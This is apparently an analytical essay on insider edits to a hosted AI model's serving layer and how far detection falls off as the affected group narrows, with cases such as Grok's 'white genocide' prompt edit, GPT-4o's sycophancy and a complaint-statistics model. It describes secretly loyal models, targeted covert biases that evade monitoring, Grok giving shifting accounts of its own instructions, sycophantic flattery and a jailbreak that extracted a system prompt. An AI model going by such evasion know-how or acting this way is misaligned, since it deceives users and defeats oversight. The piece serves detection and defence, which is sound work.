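# Covert changes to a hosted AI model: who notices when they reach everyone, and when they reach only a few

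## What can be changed between the user and the model

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, use a hosted one, which runs on computers that a company (the provider) controls. They reach it over the internet, through a chat app or an API, the connection that other software uses to send requests. Users don't have a copy of the model, so they read the text the provider sends back and trust that it came from the model they chose, working under its usual instructions.

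A model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which the provider sets by training. Retraining is slow and expensive, and for many purposes it is unnecessary. The provider can change what users read without changing the weights by editing the serving layer, the ordinary software that handles requests before they reach the model and outputs before they reach the user. One small part of this layer, for example, is the code that adds a list of the company's current products to the start of each chat.

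Providers change how they serve their models all the time, mostly for routine reasons. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes from outside, lists safety updates, cost and infrastructure work among the motives, and says providers often give no notice. A change that someone at the company makes in secret is a harder case. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI companies can learn from personnel security, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust, typically by exploiting legitimate access. For a hosted model, the relevant insider is someone whose authorised access lets them change how the provider serves it, such as an engineer who is allowed to edit the model's standing instructions and secretly adds a line that favours a friend's company. Whether anyone would notice depends heavily on how many people the change reaches.

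### From the screen to the model and back

When a bakery owner asks a chat app which accounting program to buy, the request goes through four stages, according to *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The provider's software first parses the request. It then assembles everything the model will read: the question, the conversation so far and the provider's own instructions. Next, it splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. Finally, the model generates its answer one token at a time until it produces a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit. Providers also apply filters and routing around these stages, in an order that varies by provider.

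A user's question comes with account details: the user's plan, often an organisation, and usually a rough location and some history. The serving layer needs these details for billing and safety, but they also make it possible to treat one user differently from another.

A user's question often goes through an input filter first. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a typical arrangement, in which a set of classification models examines both the user's prompt and the model's reply. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks its Fable 5 model for help with a restricted biology task, or when the model produces something harmful. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files,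 web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

A provider can also change routing, the choice of which model or server answers. Some routing is meant only to choose where a model runs. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's clouds; Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* states the aim that users should get the same quality on all of them. Other routing changes the model on purpose. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that moves conversations showing signs of acute distress to models better suited to them. Routing can also depend on money and capacity. In October 2026, ChatGPT automatically moved subscribers to a $200-a-month plan to an older model once they used up their weekly allowance of the top one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other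 models in ChatGPT*.

How much of this the user can see varies. When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model, Anthropic's apps normally pass it to a less capable model, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Software that uses the API can read the same name from a field in the response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if a customer has set up automatic switching on Anthropic's servers, the system stores which model took over for about an hour after a switch, and may send later turns of that conversation straight to that model. Those turns lack the usual handover marker, but they still include the model's name and an entry in the usage record. An investigator who saves only the text of the answers would miss the switch. The serving layer produces all of these labels, so they are good evidence of an ordinary switch but much weaker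 evidence if the serving layer itself is under suspicion.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider adds to a conversation, and users usually do not see it. Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain habits, such as discussing topics factually. An extra sentence telling the model to recommend a particular accounting program could change the baker's answer, which would still read like ordinary advice. Publishing system prompts helps, but readers learn only what one group of users should be getting. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of each current model's core prompt, used in some chats when web search is off. Other chats run on versions that Anthropic does not publish, and updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API.

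Sampling settings act later, while the model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. The software divides the model's raw score for each token, z, by the temperature T before converting scores into probabilities, so each probability is proportional to exp(z/T). A low T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, and top-p is 0.99, the software keeps the first three, whose total of 0.995 passes the threshold, and never draws the fourth. Anthropic typically sets top-p to 0.99 or 0.999.

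Changing the temperature or top-p can make a model's answers duller or more erratic, but it cannot by itself make the model prefer one company's product. These settings matter to an investigator mainly because they control random sampling, which can give two users with identical accounts different answers to the same question even when nobody has tampered with anything. Testers used to reduce this noise by setting the temperature to zero, but that option is becoming less available. On Claude Sonnet 5, the software ignores any temperature, top-p or similar value that a customer sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

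The answer may pass through an output filter on its way back to the user. Anthropic's system can block an answer before the first word or partway through. The API still reports the response as successful, but gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology.

The baker receives a few paragraphs of advice, and an API customer receives the answer plus some accounting data. Chen and colleagues, who study providers that secretly lengthen answers to earn more, note that users cannot observe the pipeline and cannot determine what the service would have answered without the interference. The second limit matters more, because someone with a single answer has nothing to compare it to, however closely they read it.

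Some customers buy access through a gateway, a third-party service that offers many providers' models through one connection and adds its own serving layer. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports that users typically do not learn which model a gateway chose, and that a gateway may silently drop part of a long conversation that exceeds its limits. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) found a proxy that switched off the safety filters on Google's Gemini models without logging the change, and a gateway that sent requests to a different provider after errors while reporting success. If an odd answer came through a gateway, the investigator has to rule out the gateway before suspecting anyone at the provider.

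### Changes for everyone and changes for a few

A global change applies to every user and every request, such as an instruction in every conversation to mention a particular software company. A targeted change applies only to certain accounts, regions, topics or customers. The same instruction would be targeted if it took effect only for accounts in one country. Targeting by topic is easy to overlook because, in principle, any user could encounter the change. But if the instruction applies only to questions about accounting software, most users will never ask a question that triggers it.

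The scope of a change is the share of users and requests it affects. Suppose 2% of all requests come from one country, and one in 200 of those concerns accounting software. A change limited to requests about accounting software from that country would affect one request in 10,000.

Changes can also be limited to a single tenant, which is one organisation's separate share of a hosted service, with its own accounts and settings. For example, a bank whose 3,000 employees all use the model under the bank's contract is one tenant. Tenants differ by design. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud configure the filters on prompts and replies for OpenAI's models, but only customers it has approved may turn the filters off. Being able to treat one organisation differently is therefore a normal product feature and doesn't indicate wrongdoing.

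Crowd detection happens when many users discover a change by publishing and comparing the odd answers they get. In May 2025, for example, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed that it kept bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Crowd detection requires no special access or planning, but enough people must see the odd answers and recognise them as odd, which becomes less likely as the change reaches fewer users.

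### Why a difference proves little by itself

Anyone who compares two accounts will find differences, most of them innocent. Many come from the provider's safety rules, which can deliberately give two people different answers to the same question sent at the same time. OpenAI gives users it judges to be under 18 a more protected version of ChatGPT, and it uses that version by default when it is unsure of someone's age, so an adult can get it by mistake. OpenAI also tells users who run into its extra checks on cybersecurity and biology requests that these depend partly on recent account activity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as an input to its safeguards, and describes programmes through which verified security and life-science organisations can get fewer restrictions or access to more capable models.

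A simpler reason users get different models is price. In October 2026, OpenAI ran standard chats on a model named Sol for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and on the cheaper Luna for free users and Go subscribers. Administrators of business workspaces could restrict the choice further. Product trials add temporary differences. Anthropic deploys changes to small "canary" groups before everyone else, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list many betas and gradual rollouts that reach some accounts days before others.

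Local law can also require a provider to withhold a feature or handle data differently in one country, but it is hard for outsiders to tell when law is the cause. For example, when OpenAI launched its always-on agents in September 2026, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It gave no reason in the release notes, so regulation is only a reasonable guess.

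A model's answers through the API and on the web can differ widely for unknown reasons. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several companies' models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. In February 2026, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web, where thirteen of fifteen runs returned zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it a lower score through the API (15) than on the web (about 36), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave it 20 or 21 on both. The exact gaps should be treated with some caution, because the study tested one claim, had few web runs and could fix the temperature only on the API, but a gap of almost 70 points is hard to attribute to chance. Scarso and colleagues list system prompts, safety layers, routing, sampling settings, user context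 and silent updates as factors that could affect the answers, but say they do not know why the two versions of Grok diverged.

A change hidden from users can still be official policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers about advanced AI development. Users could not see when this happened, Fortune said, but the model's 319-page safety document disclosed the practice. An insider's covert change differs from a clumsy product decision because the company did not authorise it. Users cannot tell from the model's answers whether a change was authorised, so that information has to come from the provider's records or the people who work there.

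### Who is in a position to notice

Much of the concern about covert changes comes from work on secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company, for example. Researchers have mostly studied loyalties trained into the weights, but an insider who controls the serving layer might get similar behaviour by adding a hidden instruction, and could limit it to the users who matter most.

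A covert change that reaches every user has millions of potential witnesses, including journalists, researchers and competitors who test the model for their own purposes. If it reaches only a few users, they are the only potential witnesses, and they may have no reason to suspect anything. An investigator can listen to what users report, compare answers across accounts, run statistical tests on the model's output, or ask the provider for its records of who changed what. These methods detect different kinds of changes. For example, an auditor who tests the public service every hour from their own account will learn nothing about an instruction that applies only to one bank.

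## How users catch a change made for everyone

In the best-known unauthorised change to a hosted chatbot, an edit made Grok bring up South African politics in May 2025. Users caught it in less than a day. Other changes that reach everyone may take longer to catch, because Grok's answers were unusually easy to notice.

Crowd detection takes five steps. Somebody sees an odd answer, recognises it as odd and publishes it. Other people then reproduce it, and the press or the provider responds. If any step fails, the change can stay in place.

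### What each step needs

Researchers studied this kind of discovery before chatbots were common. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe how ordinary users detect, understand and question problematic machine behaviour during daily use. They collected 15 cases and examined four closely, two about how Twitter cropped photos and two about ratings on Yelp and Booking.com. The four cases show where crowds succeed and where they get stuck, though none involves a rogue insider.

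Seeing an odd answer requires only that someone asks a question the change affects. A change to every answer makes that nearly certain.

Recognising the answer as odd is harder, because the user must already have some idea of what it should have been. On Booking.com, unhappy hotel guests who gave the lowest mark in every category could tell that something was wrong because they expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10 and got 2.5. A bakery owner who asks which accounting program to use has no such expectation, because they don't already know the answer. Having similar faults in mind also helps. In September 2020, the person who started one of the Twitter investigations was posting about Zoom's trouble with a colleague's darker skin when Twitter's preview cropped that colleague out.

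To publicize a change, users need a place where strangers will see their report. Yelp had discussion forums, where small business owners discussed their suspicion that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Booking.com guests had no way to talk to each other on the site, so they put their complaints about its scoring into hotel reviews. In these two cases, publicity was a poor guide to whether users were right. The Yelp suspicion led to almost 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful, and nobody proved the bias. The Booking.com guests were right but got little attention, though the company eventually lowered its minimum score to 1. A private chat with a model is more like Booking.com than Yelp, because users can't talk to each other there.

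Users can tell a fault from a fluke by trying to reproduce it, and Twitter users did this well. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that the software favoured McConnell's red tie, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Faults in language models are harder to reproduce. Their answers are randomly sampled, so a stranger who fails to reproduce an odd answer hasn't shown that the first user was mistaken. The change may also be gone by the time they try.

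Whether users get a response depends partly on luck. In January 2019, a user noticed that Twitter's image-cropping software cut two women's heads out of a picture and kept two men's in. Only a handful of people joined in, and little came of it. In 2020, thousands of people interacted over how the software cropped people of different races, and Twitter promised to change how it cropped pictures. The people who started the two investigations had followings of comparable size. Shen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the different responses, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but don't settle on one.

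*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites both later behavioural studies of how users find harmful behaviour that expert-led audits miss and efforts to enlist users in the search. Twitter announced a "bias bounty", a programme encouraging people to find and report such faults. None of this work measures how often users catch faults, though. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and found the rest by searching news and social media, where a fault that nobody noticed would not appear.

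### Grok on 14 May 2025

Grok answers people on X (formerly Twitter) when they mention its account in a post. According to xAI, the unauthorised change to the reply bot's system prompt happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. White South Africans were already in the news. On Monday, the United States had welcomed a group of them as refugees. On Tuesday, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had shared a post claiming that hundreds of white crosses along a South African street each stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked about the claim, Grok corrected it and said the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*.

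xAI later said that the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The response turned up almost everywhere. People who asked about HBO's changes of name, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match got remarks about "white genocide", the unfounded claim that there is an organised campaign to exterminate white South Africans. A user who wanted an analysis of a video of a small pig got the same. In an exchange that CNN found and Madison365 republished, a user had asked Grok to describe someone in the style of a pirate. It began sensibly, then moved on to South Africa without dropping the pirate voice.

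Users could see that these answers were wrong without knowing anything about South Africa. They could also publish them easily, because Grok's replies on X are public by default, unlike those in an ordinary chat app. Ars Technica's *xAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa* (2025) describes searching the account's replies for "genocide" or "Boer", a word for a white farmer, and finding dozens if not hundreds of posts in unrelated conversations. Many replies were open to inspection. The sample in *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people used the bot, contains 169,137 complete pairs of a user's post and Grok's reply, collected between 7 March and 28 May 2025.

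Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Others quickly reproduced it. NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC got the same kind of answer from several X accounts. This made it unlikely that the answers depended on who was asking. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a paragraph on white genocide. She told the Associated Press that chatbot outputs are typically random, so the near-identical points in unrelated replies meant someone had hard-coded them (carried by Newsday, 2025).

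The 3:15 a.m. start time comes from xAI alone, and press reports give only rough times for what followed. CNBC wrote that users noticed the behaviour on Wednesday afternoon, which was at least almost six hours after the change if CNBC meant New York time. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) reports that Grok had stopped by that afternoon, and CNN found many of the replies deleted by late afternoon. The change therefore probably lasted less than 14 hours, whichever time zone the reporters meant. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) mentions screenshots from "the past few days", which would put some of the answers before the change, but Axios could not immediately verify them.

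The deletions made investigation harder. By the time Axios published, the replies it described were no longer visible, and Ars Technica had to replace some of its links with archived copies. Users who had only taken screenshots had weaker evidence than those who had archived the page.

Grok's own explanations were poor evidence. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have received an instruction to address the topic, but by Thursday morning it was denying this. It also gave Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist, what it presented as the verbatim text of the instruction. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* printed the text with a warning that Grok might be telling questioners what they wanted to hear. Grok could also read posts on X, and it cited users' posts and news stories as evidence that someone had adjusted it, so its explanation may have partly repeated what others were already saying.

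xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change and after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and said that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process. The company promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, so that outsiders could review each change.
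- It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to incidents that its automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person responsible, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted, or say what happened to the staff involved. Many reports blamed an employee, but Gizmodo pointed out that xAI's statement did not actually say so. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access, or why the edit at first went unnoticed inside the company. For xAI's own safety staff, the failure to explain why the edit went unnoticed is the most serious omission, because without that explanation nobody can tell whether the company would have found the change without its users. Two months later, when Grok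 posted antisemitic comments, CBS News reported that xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly, which may well be true, although users can only report problems they recognise.

Golbeck thought whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. That seems likely. If the instruction had changed only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen the difference, and many of those who did would have taken it for Grok's usual answer.

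### The flattering GPT-4o

The previous month, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, also reached everyone, but its fault was a matter of degree. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had authorised the update and made it by further training, so it was neither an insider's work nor a change confined to the serving layer. It is still a useful comparison because any single answer could pass for normal.

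The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's account, changing a few instructions in the system prompt quickly removed much of the problem for everyone. Someone with the same access could presumably make the model more sycophantic just as quickly.

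Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. It had no launch test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

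Users saw ChatGPT uncritically praise almost any idea and sometimes support outright delusions, VentureBeat (2025) reported. It told one person that selling "shit on a stick" was a brilliant business plan. Examples like that spread because they are funny and because readers can judge them without having used the model.

The A/B test had an unaffected group for comparison, which users rarely have. It still missed the fault because OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and usage patterns. These reflect whether people like an answer, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and believes this may have contributed to the problem. The same test could also miss a bias added by an insider if users liked it or didn't care about it.

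OpenAI also knew it had just changed the model, and it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and reading feedback. After a covert edit, only the insider would know the model had changed, so the same complaints might seem like ordinary grumbling for much longer.

### Why a small, even bias can survive

Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of auditing. In instance-based auditing, one example is enough to establish the fault, as when Google's photo app labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas". Comparison-based auditing is for faults that appear only as a pattern over many cases. Latanya Sweeney, a professor, searched for her own name and saw advertisements suggesting she had an arrest record. She had to search for many names before she could say whether the advertisements discriminated by race.

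Users could spot the fault in Grok's remarks about South Africa from a single answer, but most changes a careful insider might want would show up only across many answers. Suppose the model normally recommends a certain accounting program to 30% of the people who ask, and a hidden instruction raises that to 40%. Every recommendation still reads like reasonable advice. If two users compare their answers, both answers come from the altered service, so any difference between them is chance. Telling the two rates apart by conventional statistical standards would take roughly 350 answers from before the change and another 350 from after it.

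In one respect, a global change is safer for an insider than a targeted one. If a change affects only one country, an investigator can compare the answers there with the normal answers everyone else gets. More people see a bias applied evenly to everyone, but they can't find an unaffected account on that service to compare with their own. Large numbers of users are good at finding conspicuous global changes, but I know of no comparable reason to expect them to find mild ones.

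A mild change can surface slowly, as one harmless case shows. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI saw the increase at the time but apparently did not find it very concerning. By March 2026, after another model release, some users were complaining that goblins appeared in almost every conversation, and a second internal analysis found the source. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality setting with a reward that accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to other settings. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

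Even then the habit was hard to get rid of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. Although "goblin" is a rare, funny word that anyone can search for, about four months passed between the first internal finding and the explanation. An accounting program's name would attract much less notice in an answer about accounting programs.

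The best objection to this argument is that users can compare the model's new answers with its old ones. In March 2025, Grok publicly called Musk's claims about a South African party "inaccurate" and "misleading", and the day before the edit it corrected the story about the crosses. Even if the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, a reader with those posts could have spotted the reversal.

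Comparing new answers with old ones has also revealed a subtler change. In February 2025, xAI withdrew an instruction that had stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers to the same questions remained softer than before, and tests in April found the same. The comparison didn't show why, but The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training.

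Users can also catch a change by comparing saved copies of a model's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that after the GPT-4o update, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, and compared the text with the prompt in use after the rollback. This method works only if the extracted text is genuine, which outsiders usually can't confirm.

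Old answers are useful only if somebody saved the right ones. Most people don't keep a few hundred replies to the same question, and even a public archive can lose posts to deletion. *Asking Grok* had to exclude pairs in which either post was no longer retrievable, so its sample may be missing many of the replies from 14 May. Answers can also change because the provider made an ordinary update or because the facts changed. If the accounting program has improved since last year, the model should recommend it more often.

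Rival models help with that last problem. An insider at one company can't normally alter another company's service, so a rival's answers should not contain the same bias. A single disagreement between models is weaker evidence than a change over time, since even Grok's API and web versions can give very different answers. If one model goes from recommending the program 30% of the time to 40% in a week, while three rivals' rates stay the same, the program probably didn't just get better. But this comparison only works if someone was already asking all four models the same question regularly before the change.

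## Estimating whether users will notice as the target narrows

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly crowd detection weakens as a change reaches fewer people. Suppose an insider makes a hosted model favour one accounting program, while the provider's safety staff count the complaints that users send in. The number of complaints they should expect from the change is:

expected reports per day = N × f × v × r

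Each day, N people use the service, and the change affects a fraction f of them. An affected user has a chance v of seeing an odd answer that day and recognising it as odd, and a user who recognises one has a chance r of reporting it.

If a service has 10 million daily users, v is 0.01 and r is 0.001, then about 100,000 users recognise an odd answer each day after a global change, and 100 report it. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. If the change affects only a region with 1% of the users, the provider gets about one report a day. If it affects only a tenant with 200 employees who all use the model daily, the expected number is 200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.002 reports a day, or one every 500 days on average.

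A change limited to one topic fits the same formula if f is the share of users who ask about that topic on a given day. If 1% of users do, the provider again gets one report a day.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If v and r are each ten times higher than assumed, the tenant produces a report every five days. If they are each ten times lower, even the global change produces only one report a day, which may be realistic for a mild bias in favour of an accounting program. The ratios between targets are more reliable than the totals. Whatever v and r are, a region with 1% of the users should produce about 1% of the reports that a global change would, as long as people there are equally good at noticing.

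### How many people recognise a biased answer

In published experiments, from about one in seven to nine in ten people recognised a biased answer, and the share seems to depend heavily on how blatant the bias is.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an insider's hidden instruction. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and most participants did not know this. When the chatbot was told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, and 22.3% said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When it was also told to hide this, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported bias. When it listed the sponsored books first but described them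 neutrally, 26.8% chose one.

Even the 14.6% figure probably overstates how many people would notice bias in everyday use. The researchers asked people directly whether they had noticed any, which doesn't normally happen after a chat. Some of those who said yes may have been guessing. In the group whose chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, the published figures imply that about one person in ten reported bias, and those people were wrong about most of the books they named.

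Open favouritism is much easier to spot. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 31 of 34 participants noticed when a model recommended specific Amazon products to someone who wanted to sleep better. They treated an unrequested product recommendation as a warning sign, but the bakery owner asks for a recommendation and so doesn't get that warning.

People can also notice a brand without noticing a bias. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) had 179 people try a chatbot that, for some groups, worked advertisements into its replies. In those groups, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions." The chatbot also showed some groups a "sponsored" icon, but about half of the people in them said they had missed it. It advertised at every relevant opportunity, nearly eight times per conversation on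 average, whereas an insider's instruction could affect replies far less often.

A v of 0.01 is plausible for a subtle global change. For example, v would be 0.01 if one user in ten got an answer that showed the bias on a given day, and one in ten of those users recognised the bias. For a change as conspicuous as Grok's remarks about South Africa, v would be many times higher.

### How many of them report it

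The best available data on reporting concern the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a model's answers, which few people use. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and clicked one of the buttons about 200 times, or for 0.6% of messages. They clicked at least once in 2% of conversations.

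*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives similar figures for a public website where a Claude model comments on research papers. Users voted on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments the site showed them and voted down 1.0%.

Both figures are shares of all answers, whereas r is the share of recognised bad answers that users report. Nobody knows how many bad answers users recognise but don't report. The Google study allows a rough upper limit on r. Nam and colleagues also used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' messages, and it rated about 7% of them, or roughly 2,500, as negative. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative ratings. Even if all 200 thumbs were thumbs-down given at these negative moments, the developers would have reported only 8% of those moments.

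An r of 0.001 is far below that limit, so it may be too pessimistic for a button click. It is more reasonable for a written report describing the problem, which takes more effort and is much more useful to an investigator. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 early ChatGPT users, and its response counts imply that 400 had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point and 152 had added a written comment. These counts look high next to 0.6% because they include anyone who had ever given feedback, even someone who did it once in a year. Only 17 people answered a question about their satisfaction with the company's follow-up, which suggests that few of the 152 had heard back.

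Thumbs ratings have another weakness as evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, warns that the people who rate answers are self-selected and may rate mainly the very good and very bad ones, which would probably leave out a slightly biased recommendation. Ratings do help an investigator look back in time, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones.

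A provider could get many more reports by looking for unhappy messages instead of waiting for clicks. In the Google study, unhappy messages provided a signal more than ten times as often as clicks did. This method raises r in the formula but doesn't change v, because a baker who is pleased with the recommended program sends no unhappy message.

### Picking the reports out of ordinary complaints

The provider's staff see the complaints that a change provokes mixed in with baseline complaints, the many complaints about quality that arrive even when nothing has changed. In November 2026, after threads on Reddit had called Google's Gemini "dumber", the website Android Authority asked its readers whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that readers said it had in over 60% of more than 1,200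 votes. They may be right, but we can't tell from this poll, because people who vote in such polls often have a grievance, and there was no earlier poll to show how many would have said the same in a normal month.

Suppose the service in the example gets an average of 400 baseline complaints a day. If they arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation, or typical day-to-day variation, is the square root of 400, which is 20. Most days therefore bring between 360 and 440 complaints. A global change adds 100, which is five standard deviations. Chance almost never produces a jump that large, so the staff would notice it on the first day.

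The regional change adds one complaint a day, which nobody could see in a total that varies by 20. It becomes visible only when the staff add up many days. If b is the number of baseline complaints per day and s is the number that the change adds, then after d days the change has added s × d complaints. The standard deviation of the total has grown more slowly, to √(b × d). The excess reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when:

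d = 9 × b / s²

With b at 400 and s at 1, that takes 3,600 days, or almost ten years.

The staff can detect the change much sooner by counting the region's complaints separately. With 1% of the users, the region should produce about four baseline complaints a day, and the change still adds one. The formula gives 9 × 4 / 1, or 36 days. In that time the staff would expect 144 complaints, with a standard deviation of 12, and they would get about 180. This works because it excludes the 396 daily complaints from everywhere else, which add noise and contain no reports of the change.

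| Who the change affects | Extra reports per day | Days to reach three standard deviations, all complaints pooled | Days if that group is counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| A region with 1% of users | 1 | 3,600 | 36 |
| A tenant with 200 seats | 0.002 | 900 million | 18,000 |

When a group is a hundred times smaller, detection takes 10,000 times as long with pooled complaints but only a hundred times as long with separate ones. Even with separate complaints, detection is impractical for the tenant because it would take 18,000 days, or about 49 years.

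Counting standard deviations works poorly for the tenant's figures because it relies on the bell-shaped normal curve, which approximates large counts well and tiny ones badly. The tenant should produce 0.008 baseline complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A single complaint is therefore 11 standard deviations above average, which should never happen on a normal curve but happens by chance about three times a year. For counts this small, an investigator should use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of zero, one, two or more complaints directly. Even then, a complaint from the tenant is weak evidence of the insider's change, because with the change in place, four out of five of the tenant's complaints would still be about something else.

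Counting each group's complaints separately produces more false alarms, because the staff don't know in advance which group to watch. Chance alone pushes a count more than three standard deviations above average about once in 740 tries. If the staff check a hundred regions every 36 days, they can expect a false alarm roughly every nine months, which is manageable. If they split the complaints by region, topic and subscription plan into 20,000 groups, they can expect about 27 false alarms in every round, and many of the groups will be too small for the normal curve to apply. They would need a stricter threshold, which a real change would take longer to reach.

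Complaints are also harder to sort by topic than by region. The account record usually shows roughly where a user is, but a person or program has to read the conversation to learn that a complaint concerns accounting software. A topic and a region that each account for 1% of use produce the same number of reports in the model, but the provider is less likely to already have a separate count for the topic.

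Actual complaint numbers vary far more than those in the worked example. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes a study by Ookla, a company that measures internet services, of Americans' reports to Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly three times as many in March as in February. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when a service got more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four AI apps had a total of 51 such days that quarter, and 39 were Claude's. In the worked example, a day would need more than 4,000 complaints to qualify, so the 500 that a global change produces would fall far short. Most people go to Downdetector about outages, not odd answers, and complaints about quality may be steadier. Still, a baseline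 that nearly triples in a month makes any calculation over 36 days doubtful, and one over 3,600 days even more so.

Tracking each region's share of all complaints, instead of its count, partly solves this problem. If complaints double everywhere because the service is growing, the shares stay the same. The regional change would raise that region's share from 1% to about 1.25%. A local outage or news story can also raise the share, so an increase is a reason to read the complaints but doesn't by itself show that the model was changed.

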